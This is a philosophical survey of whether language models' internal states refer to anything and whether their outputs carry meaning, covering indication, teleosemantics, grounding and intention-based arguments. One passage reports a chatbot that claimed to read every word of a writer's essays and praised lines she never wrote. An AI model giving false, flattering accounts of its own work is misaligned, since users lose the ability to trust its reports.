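People speak because of their desires as well as their beliefs. They want to inform, warn or comfort someone. Frankish finds no reason to attribute such desires to a chatbot, which would gain nothing by informing anybody. He attributes just one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and must give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. On this view, a chess computer likewise wants only to play chess, and ChatGPT was only making moves in a game when it wrote that Balzac married in Berdychiv and that Sally should go there. It was not asserting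 the one or advising the other. Frankish calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but only one goal.

This account conflicts with the stakes argument, because it attributes beliefs about Balzac to a system that has nothing at stake. Frankish holds that a system can have content without having needs, but that warning or promising requires something more. A defender of the stakes argument will say that the shallow theory makes beliefs too easy to have, and one of Frankish's remarks supports this. He considers whether the model might really believe something about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", namely that it would be a truthful move in the game. He suspects that the two descriptions are equivalent, because they predict the same answers. But a belief about a novelist is different from a belief about a string of words,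 and if the theory can't distinguish them, it doesn't establish that the model's states are about anything beyond the text.

The chat game fits a system that only answers messages. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their speech is connected with so much else they do. Language models now also run commands, edit files and operate other software, and a user may predict such a system best by supposing that it wants a program to pass its tests. The system would then have more goals, but still no needs. The hibernation robot would need energy, and it could benefit from bargaining with a rival for it or warning an ally of danger. So Frankish's reason for denying that a chatbot warns or advises anyone would not apply to the robot, even though the sleeper built it to keep the sleeper alive.

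## Meaning from selection, learning and training

Frankish's method can't distinguish a belief about Balzac from a belief about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", because both predict the same answers. Some philosophers have looked for facts that would distinguish such contents without relying on an interpreter. They have considered what causes a state and why the system has that state in the first place.

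### Indication and the frog

The simplest causal relation of this sort is indication. Smoke indicates fire, and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button. Fred Dretske defined indication in terms of probability in 1981. On his definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given that state and certain background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable.

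An indicator can't be wrong on either definition. Dennett repeats Dretske's example of a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. The ring doesn't indicate a visitor, even falsely, because with faulty wiring a ring no longer guarantees that someone is pressing the button. On the weaker definition, dark clouds indicate rain because they make it more probable, and they still indicated it if the day stays dry.

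A frog's eye sends a signal to its brain when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps. It usually catches a fly, but if someone tosses a lead pellet, the frog swallows that too. If the signal means "fly", it was wrong about the pellet, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing" or "fly or pellet", it was correct. We can turn any apparent error into a success by adding its cause to what the signal means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and associate it with Jerry Fodor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it against machine-learning researchers who move from an engineer's use of the word "representation" to a philosopher's.

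A more ambitious interpretation of a signal is sometimes better than the least ambitious one. Dennett describes Valentino Braitenberg's attempt to explain why so many animals, from fish to people, have special detectors for patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Almost nothing in nature looks like that except another animal facing the viewer, so the detector's signal may mean, roughly, "someone is looking at you". The reason to prefer this interpretation to "vertical symmetry" is what the detector does for the animal, since nothing in its wiring favours it.

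### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to do without purposes and use only causes. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", but so do mules that someone has painted with stripes. On his theory, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, a concept is about zebras if two conditions hold:

1. There is a lawful causal connection between zebras and the concept.
2. Anything else that causes the concept does so only because zebras do.

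The dependence is asymmetric, meaning it runs only one way. If zebras didn't make people think "zebra", painted mules wouldn't either. But if people learned to spot the paint, zebras would still make them think "zebra". So the concept means "zebra" and not "zebra or painted mule".

The chief counterexample to Fodor's test involves the pattern a zebra produces on the retina. Seeing a zebra makes someone think "zebra" only because of this striped, horse-shaped pattern. If the pattern stopped causing that thought, seeing zebras would stop causing it too. But if zebras lost their stripes, the pattern would still cause the thought whenever something else produced it. Fodor's test therefore implies that the concept is about the pattern. He replied that people can also recognise zebras from hoofprints or a sign at the zoo, so there is no single pattern on which all the other causes depend.

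This is a reasonable reply for people, but a frog has only one way to detect a fly. Under Fodor's theory, the frog's signal is about small, dark, moving things, so the frog was right about the pellet. Similarly, the heating device with a forward model has only one thermometer, so under the theory its reading would be about the voltage in the sensor and not the temperature of the room.

### Dretske's recruited indicators

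Dretske explained error by adding learning to indication. Suppose a pigeon is in a box with a red lamp and a disc to peck.

1. The pigeon has an internal state that occurs when the lamp is on. So far, the state only indicates the lamp.
2. Pecking the disc brings grain when the lamp is on, and nothing when it is off.
3. The grain strengthens the connection between the state and pecking. The state now causes the pigeon to peck, and it has this role because of what it indicated.
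4. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the lamp. If a reflection later produces the state while the lamp is off, the pigeon pecks in vain and the state misrepresents the lamp as on.

The third step makes meaning part of the explanation of behaviour. In 1985 Dretske complained that the meaning of a computer's symbols made no difference to what it did with them. An engineer can assign a function to a state, as the makers of the vending machine did, but what counts as an error then depends on the engineer's purposes, and Dretske wanted functions that were independent of them.

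This is why he told Dennett that the hibernation robot could acquire original meaning but couldn't have it when it was first built. However well its engineers foresaw its surroundings, they could only assign functions to its states. Once the robot had learned from its surroundings, its states could have functions that nobody assigned.

Fodor objected that this account has to separate learning from later use, but nothing clearly marks where learning ends. If a reflection had sometimes produced the state while the pigeon was still learning, the state would have indicated "lamp or reflection", and a later response to a reflection would not be an error. So errors can begin only after learning ends. The account also doesn't clearly settle whether the state means that the lamp is on or that grain is available, since it indicated both during training.

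It also assigns no content to an animal's unlearned states, such as the frog's signal. Dretske accepted this and denied that any beliefs are innate.

### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's account covers innate states, because the history it relies on can be evolutionary. Theories that derive content from functions with this kind of history are called teleosemantic. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) explains her approach with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkey that responds is its consumer. The consumer's behaviour determines the content, since the call is true when the response would help the monkey survive. If the response is to climb a tree, which helps against leopards but not against eagles, the call means that there is a leopard.

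The same reasoning applies inside an animal. The frog's eye produces the signal, and the mechanisms that control its tongue and digestion are the signal's consumers. Swallowing things helped the frog's ancestors when those things were food, which explains why frogs still have both the signal and the response to it. So the signal means "food", and the frog was wrong about the pellet.

Millikan does not require the signal to be reliable. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that an animal may do better to raise many false alarms about predators than to miss a single one. Most of its alarms would then be false but still about predators.

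Teleosemantics does not entirely solve the problem of competing contents. Karen Neander, who also bases content on natural selection, argues that the corresponding signal in toads means "small, dark, moving thing", because selection favoured toads whose eyes responded to such things. She and Millikan can agree about every event in the animal's evolution and still disagree about what the signal means, because Neander asks what the detector responds to and Millikan asks what has to be there for the response to be useful. Millikan's answer better fits the idea of meaning something *to* the frog, because the frog needs food and has no use for small dark things as such.

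*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies another limit. Teleosemantics can explain which content a state has in a system that already makes organised use of its states, but it assumes that organisation without explaining it. An untrained neural network has no such organisation, so training has to produce both the states and the parts that use them.

### Whether training is selection

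Engineers usually adjust a network's numbers by gradient descent, which moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = *w* − *r* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

Here *w* is the number and *r* controls the size of the step. Suppose the heating device has to learn how much the strong heater adds in an hour. The true figure is 8 degrees, but the device starts with 3. With the room at 18 degrees, it predicts 18 − 1 + 3 = 20, and the thermometer then reads 25. If the error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the reading, its slope is 2 × (20 − 25) = −10. With *r* at 0.1, the figure rises from 3 to 4. The next time the room is at 18 degrees, the device predicts 21, the slope is −8 and the figure rises to 4.8. After enough repetitions, the figure settles close to 8.

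This is unlike natural selection in some ways. There is no population of rival figures, and the changes are calculated rather than random like mutations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these differences don't matter to teleosemantics, because both are optimising processes, with a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That can't be quite enough, since a boulder rolling downhill also minimises something and has no function. Dretske and Millikan need a feature to be there because of what it did. The heating figure meets this condition, because each change to it depended on how its latest prediction compared with the thermometer, and it stayed at 8 because 8 gave correct predictions.

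Training also settles whether a sum is about a room or a bank account, which Dietrich's theory left open. The device learned its figure from this heater through this thermometer, so the figure is about the heater, however anyone labels it. If the occupants bring back the old heater, which adds only 3 degrees, the figure will be wrong by the standard set in training.

But people set up the training and decided what counted as an error. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work well, and asked what makes a language model different. There may be no difference in kind, and a teleosemanticist could accept that a tuned controller has a little content too.

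Engineers choose what a network is trained to do, but it doesn't follow that any meaning in the network comes from them. A shepherd who breeds dogs also chooses what counts as success, yet few people would say that a sheepdog's perception of sheep gets its meaning from the shepherd. The comparison is imperfect, because a dog's ancestors could perceive things before anyone bred them, whereas an untrained network has no earlier meanings to build on.

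Different kinds of training may produce different kinds of system. In supervised learning, the training program corrects each output against a right answer, as it did with the temperature predictions. In reinforcement learning, which produced the Sokoban networks, the reward may come several steps after the action that earned it. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because they learn to exploit how their outputs affect what they encounter next. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their surroundings may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

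If Dretske is right about content, the anticipation argument's first premise, which equates meaning with anticipating consequences, is too strong. Anticipating consequences would let the pigeon do more with its state, but the state could mean that the lamp is on even if the pigeon has only acquired a habit of pecking and expects nothing.

### Predicting text or tracking the world

Most of a language model's training compares its output with text, not with measurements of the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the lists of numbers inside such a model could refer to anything in the world without borrowing their meaning from people. This is Harnad's grounding problem, applied to lists of numbers instead of symbols. They answer that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning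 gave it the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. Text about enriched uranium carries information about uranium because some of the people who contributed to the text had direct contact with it. Most people, too, know about enriched uranium only through what others say or write. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also traces any reference that language models achieve to human practice, which leaves patterns in language that training turns into stable numerical relations.

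It is harder to show that a model's state has the function of tracking the world, because the model's immediate task is to predict the next fragment of text. A prediction is right if it matches the text, even if the text is false. But one function can serve another, as a heart contracts to pump blood. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two ways predicting text could come to serve a function that involves the world.

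After their initial training, language models are often trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Developers ask the raters to favour accurate answers, among other things. If an internal state survives this training because it helped the model give true answers, its function depends on how the world is. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

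The other is prediction alone. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the wording. Their main example is the Othello network, which kept a record of the board because this helped it predict moves. They make this claim only for limited domains, and games have unusually strict rules. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic and suggest that a model could predict a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. It might, but the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without using Newton's law is a reason to check each case.

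Similarity between a network and the world is not enough for meaning either. The activations that a language model produces for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differ from one another in roughly the way the colours do. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such similarities are easy to find and may be coincidences. They may also be by-products. The activations might match how people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours, and only the match with word use might explain what the model does.

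Williams compares this with certain cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so the network resembles a map. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses this resemblance to find the shortest way to a goal, and using it well gets the rat there. A language model that only produces text seems to succeed just by producing the right words, so it is unclear how a resemblance to the colours themselves could explain its success. Williams still considers it a real possibility that text-only models represent things outside language.

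The requirement that a system exploit the resemblance owes much to Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory allows the history to be one of learning as well as evolution. Shea emphasizes the parts of a system that use a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends that researchers who want to know what a network's activations represent find out which other parts of the network respond to them and what task those parts carry out.

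*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the teleosemantic approach but argues that current models do not meet its requirements. Before people rate its answers, a model represents only which words occur together. The ratings then direct its representations towards what people believe rather than towards the world. Suppose all the raters are wrong about which river is the longest in some country. The model would get higher ratings if its internal state tracked their opinion than if it tracked the rivers' true lengths. When the raters are right, both states do equally well, just as "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" describe what a frog snaps at equally well until someone throws it a pellet.

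This is a serious objection to the argument from ratings. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) had already asked whether language models could be just as successful without any reference to the world. If success means pleasing raters, it seems they could. But the objection applies only where people's opinions determine what counts as success. If training rewards a model when its code passes a test, the model gets no reward for a false belief about the code, however many people share that belief.

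Robots provide another such check. In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent systems from Google and the company Physical Intelligence, whose training connects what a robot perceives and does with whether it succeeds. Attaching a body to a language model is not enough to give the model's states new reference. In SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps that a robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model's states gain no new reference from the robot. This helps with the disagreement over the robot reply to Searle, because a camera and legs would contribute to meaning only if the system learned through them, and Searle's example of a man following fixed rules leaves out such learning.

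The two also suggest that a model's states might have contents that match no human concept. A state might track some mixture of features that happened to earn good ratings, rather than the length of rivers or what raters believe about it.

### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on Dretske's and Millikan's theories its states have no content, at least at first. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for language models, in which the random numbers in an untrained model happen to be exactly those of a trained one. The two models would respond identically to every prompt, but only the trained one would refer to anything.

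Some people think this refutes the theories, since Swampman seems to be thinking about Davidson's friends when it greets them. Defenders reply that they are explaining what meaning is in the real world, as chemists explained what water is. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, but that doesn't show the chemists were wrong.

Software provides more ordinary cases. Suppose one heating device learned the figure 8, and the occupants typed the same figure into another. The devices now behave identically. On Dretske's account, the learned figure has a function of its own, while the typed figure has only the function that the occupants assigned to it. If the manufacturer then copies the learned figure into a thousand new devices, the new devices have it because it worked in the first. For Millikan, such copying can pass on a function, as reproduction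 does. Dretske tied content to the learning of the individual system, so he might say that the copies don't have any yet. The question matters for chatbots, because people who use one are using a copy of a network that a company trained earlier.

Mark Bickhard objects to any theory on which functions consist in history. He holds in *The Interactivist Model* that processes have their causal powers because of how they are organised. The two heating devices have the same organisation now, so the difference in their histories can't affect what either does. If content depends on that difference, content doesn't affect what they do either, and it can't explain how meaning guides behaviour. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the related complaint that a new trait that helps bacteria survive seems to have a function immediately, but on the historical theory it has none until selection has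 favoured it over generations.

Dretske's defenders can answer by separating two things to be explained about the pigeon. It is pecking now because it is in a certain internal state, and that state leads to pecking rather than preening because it indicated the lamp while the pigeon was learning. So what the state indicated does explain the pigeon's behaviour, because it explains how the pigeon came to be organised as it is. Other familiar properties also depend on history. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a burn with another cause might look and feel exactly the same.

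This is a good answer to the charge that history explains nothing, but it doesn't fully meet Bickhard's demand that the system be able to detect its own errors. A history of selection doesn't guarantee that the system can do this now. The frog that swallowed the pellet was wrong by a standard that its ancestors' successes established, and it has no access to those successes. Dennett thinks a state can mean something to an animal even if the animal can't find out what it means.

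### Success without anything to lose

Indication alone can't explain error because it involves no standard of success. Dretske and Millikan both add one. The standard is survival and reproduction for the frog, getting grain for the pigeon, and a low error or a high rating for a network. It need not matter to the system whose states have content, so adding it does not by itself concede the stakes argument.

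A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because the sting tears out of its body. On Millikan's account, the internal state that makes the bee attack still represents an intruder, because such attacks protected the colonies of earlier bees. The state doesn't have to help the bee itself survive. Dretske's account doesn't require a benefit to the individual either. When a pigeon is trained with grain, the grain satisfies its hunger, but its only role in the account is to strengthen a connection between an internal state and a movement. Anything else that strengthened the same connection under the same conditions could replace the grain, whether or not it benefited the pigeon.

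In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that the information a state carries has helped the system persist or reproduce, which sounds closer to the conditions of life. In a network, however, what persists through training is a pattern of numbers, and it persists because nothing triggers the training program to change it. The theory does not depend on whether a network could still gain or lose something from a reward.

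If either Dretske or Millikan is right, a system's states can be about something, and can be wrong, even if the system has nothing to lose. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Even if these theories solve it, defenders of the stakes argument may be asking for something different. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do not credit language models with understanding, and they compare a model's states to brain cells that detect edges without knowing anything about edges. On their view, a state in a model could refer to rain even if rain made no difference to the model. A defender of the stakes argument can accept this and still deny that rain means anything to the model.

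## Whether a language model's words have meaning without stakes

Whether a sentence has meaning is a separate question from whether the language model that produced it means anything by it. A model can output "It will rain tonight", and people will read it as a forecast, even if no state inside the model refers to rain.

Philosophers call what a person wants to convey speaker meaning, and what the words themselves mean semantic meaning. The two can differ for people as well. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four. The doctor never meant to order this, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

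Marks can also look like a sentence without meaning anything. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like writing. Sceptics think a model's output is like the ant's trail. Their opponents can compare the output to the doctor's message, which had a meaning its sender did not intend.

### An octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the sceptical view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will respond to anything A writes. But it has never seen the things they discuss, so if it were shown several objects, it couldn't pick out the one that a word refers to.

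Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, which is all a model gets from raw text. The argument, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, is that a system with no perceptual contact with the things people talk about can't learn what people intend to communicate.

The octopus is in much the same position as Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object that the octopus story sets too high a standard. They point out that they can write about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there, and that someone who is completely wrong about who the logician Kurt Gödel was can still use his name to refer to him. This is a good reply about any single word, but the examples don't show that someone could be in the octopus's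 position with every word at once. A person who couldn't pick out Gödel could still pick out a chair, whereas the octopus can't pick out anything.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) questions whether form contains so little information about meaning. Networks learn a list of numbers for each word, and the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", even though nobody labelled these words as masculine or feminine. Where a word occurs depends partly on what it means, so a network can recover some facts about meaning from text. But these facts concern how words relate to one another, and it takes a further argument to show that "king" refers to kings when a network produces it.

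### The argument from intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, gives a more general argument:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable communicative intentions, along with beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the words that language models output have no meaning.

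Their main example for the first premise is a speaker called Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention made "bat" refer to the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

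Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words to the conventions of one particular language. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The necessary intentions can be implicit. Sita intends the animal simply because her concept of the animal led her to say "bat".

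For the second premise, they point to how models process text. A program cuts the text into fragments, which often aren't meaningful units, and gives each a number. The fragment "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about animals or baseball. The same type of network can process images, brain scans or proteins, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for language. Training only teaches the model which fragments are likely to follow which others. So they argue that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next fragment.

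The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Grindrod explains that current models then replace each word's initial list of numbers with one that depends on the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two senses of "racket", because one tends to appear near words such as "tennis" and the other near words such as "din". There is good evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way and use the distinction when they produce text. The point about labels would also count against people, since a nerve cell has no label showing whether its signals come from the eye or the ear.

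This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that an implicit intention be a concept that leads to a word. A model would have one if the state that leads it to output "bat" were a concept of the animal. They deny that any state in a model is a concept, but the theories of Dretske and Millikan might allow that some are. The second premise therefore depends on what a model's internal states represent, which is unsettled.

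### Why the words seem meaningful

People do learn things from chatbots, which is hard to explain if the words are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning themselves, and they call this "ersatz meaning". If Sita came across an ant's trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that an English speaker had written it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here refers to the animal or the sports equipment. The reader assumes it is the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false, and so learns something true.

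Stone and Stojnić think this makes it needlessly hard to say what is wrong with a chatbot's answers. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It said it was reading every word, and it praised lines she had never written. The obvious criticism is that these statements were false, but a meaningless string can't be false. A sceptic can say they were false on the interpretation any reader would give them. That works, but the same could be said of the doctor's message to the nurse, and it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had only seemed to mean something.

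### What else could give words their meaning

According to Stone and Stojnić, three claims conflict: that chatbots' words have meaning, that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Anyone who rejects the second has to explain what else gives words their meaning.

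On one view, a language model's words get their meaning from their history of use in a community. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model likewise learns from words that already have a history of meaningful use, and that this history is enough for its words to refer.

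Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that picking up a name isn't enough to refer to its bearer. In an example from Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. To go on referring to the emperor, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others have used it. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that only a very slight intention would be needed, and that nobody has shown models lack it. History explains how the name "Muhammad" can refer to a person, but millions of people have that name. When a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, something about this use has to make the name refer to him and not to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

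Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead base meaning on relations among concepts. On this view, known as conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning is the part it plays in reasoning. The view works best for words such as "and". Someone who accepts "it is cold" and "it is dark" can infer "it is cold and dark", and someone who accepts the combined statement can infer either part. Perhaps anything that follows this pattern means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow it too. The pattern amounts to *and* only if the items it connects are already statements, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs are statements. Nouns raise a further difficulty, because relations among words might fit more than one set of things. But a large enough web of relations may leave few sensible interpretations, as McCarthy argued about codes.

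Grindrod argues that people have been applying the wrong kind of theory, and proposes applying theories of linguistic content directly to a model's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière had asked whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for mental content, and relied partly on the training that uses people's ratings. Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether those states have content.

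In Millikan's theory of language, a word or a type of sentence survives because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because of its ancestry, even if the speaker is lying or nobody believes it, and no particular state of mind has to accompany it. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same line of descent, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use those words. The ant's trail doesn't belong, because it resembles writing only by coincidence. The sentences of a simple program that picks each word using only the one before don't belong either, because the program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people use the words.

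Grindrod also adapts an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some people know the bearer of a name at first hand and can add to what the community knows about it. Others can only draw on that shared information, as everyone now does with Aristotle, but they still use the name in the full sense. Language models would always belong to the second group. As in the octopus story, something is missing, but here it is contact with things, which the model can't provide and depends on the community for. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this condition.

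### Slips of the tongue and the rules of a language

Stone and Stojnić argue that even people's words don't need intentions behind them to have meaning. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false. It means that rats belong to the family, although the contestant never intended to use the word "rats".

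Stone and Stojnić argue that which word someone has used depends on which item the brain's language system selected from its store of words, and on where that item came from. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A speaker who selects the tennis word has used that word, whatever they intended, and the conventions of the language give it its meaning. This also explains Sita's mistake, since she selected the word for the animal. A model's states likewise select between words that it learned from people, so they conclude that it outputs real English. They compare it to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

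Words such as "he" and "that" are harder, because their reference changes from one use to the next. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle their reference too. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", readers find "her" odd and take it to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make perfect sense. If readers were only working out what the writer intended, they should have no trouble. But the rules don't always give a single answer. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if she is reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence is comparing what Phil and Liz did. Something has to settle who "him" is, and when a person writes the sentence, the obvious candidate is the writer's intention.

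The quiz example shows that a word can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to use it. The example is weaker evidence about a system that never intends anything, because the contestant is a competent speaker whose words usually match their intentions. The chess comparison helps more, since the program's moves count even though it has never intended to make one.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the journal nonsite, brings intentions back but attributes them to the designers.

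When a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", the sentence is true because the thermostat's makers designed it to display truths. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a chatbot's sentences can be true or false for the same reason, since its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. If a duplicate of the chatbot arose by accident, like Swampman in Donald Davidson's thought experiment, the strings it produced would not be true. The essay denies that a model inherits reference from the posts it learned from, because training uses them only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would reveal nothing about what they are about.

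Design explains well what a thermostat's displays mean, because its makers decided what each one would stand for. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody at OpenAI decided that "those pieces" would refer to Guinzburg's essays. Lederman and Mahowald add a case in which one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be strange if only the chatbot's words had meaning.

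### Libraries and invented names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to him, although nobody meant to make it, because it derives from words a person wrote. Bibliotechnism holds that all of a model's words have meaning derived in this way.

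The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words together. Another program takes that sentence from a book and replaces the name. "Plato was born in 1564" is new and false, but it is meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if it can be understood by the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text produce more of it, though they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

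Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. If people had written the same strings in a language where they meant something very different, a model would have learned the same numbers and produced the same output. This is true, but a process can pass on meaning without being able to detect it. A photocopier would make the same marks whatever the original meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

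Invented names are harder to explain if a language model is like a library. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier texts, because none of them used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

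Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could give an invented name its reference in some other way. Raters can't be essential, since models seem able to refer with new names without being trained on ratings. The person who wrote the prompt can't be either, because a random process could have generated the same prompt. Readers are a more promising source, but if readers could give meaning to anything they learn from, then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain would be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest solution is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's intentional stance. They regard invented names as some evidence of such intentions, but not proof, and have some sympathy with the alternative that the new names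 don't refer at all.

Stone and Stojnić think the text alone can determine whom it is about. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same description, but is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has mixed up the facts. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre. Someone impressed by the case of Sita might say instead that the friend has written falsehoods about Barras. But we don't need to settle that dispute to explain the model's text. "Marion Starlight" could be short for "the person who did all this", and the words of the description already have their public meanings. This would explain the reference without an intention, though it treats the name as a disguised description, which Kripke argued ordinary names are not.

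### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever see no reason to avoid attributing intentions to models. Their argument runs:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.
3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

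They treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as all there is to having one, just as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that he committed murder. Someone could imagine an innocent explanation, but that alone wouldn't make Jones's guilt less likely. They think the octopus and the Chinese Room are imagined cases of this kind, and count for little against billions of real conversations in which people found that ChatGPT understood them.

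The first premise is the weak point. A printed list of frequently asked questions also answers questions, in the sense that its sentences are answers. Cappelen and Dever's argument requires ChatGPT to answer on purpose, and the conversations alone don't establish that it does. They reply that people are excellent at telling what has a mind. But in the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a program that turned their statements into questions by simple pattern matching, felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. A model that has learned from human writing reproduces many of the signs by which people recognise a mind, so those signs are less reliable here than with a stranger or a dog. The model's ability to handle new questions is better evidence, because a printed list can't do that.

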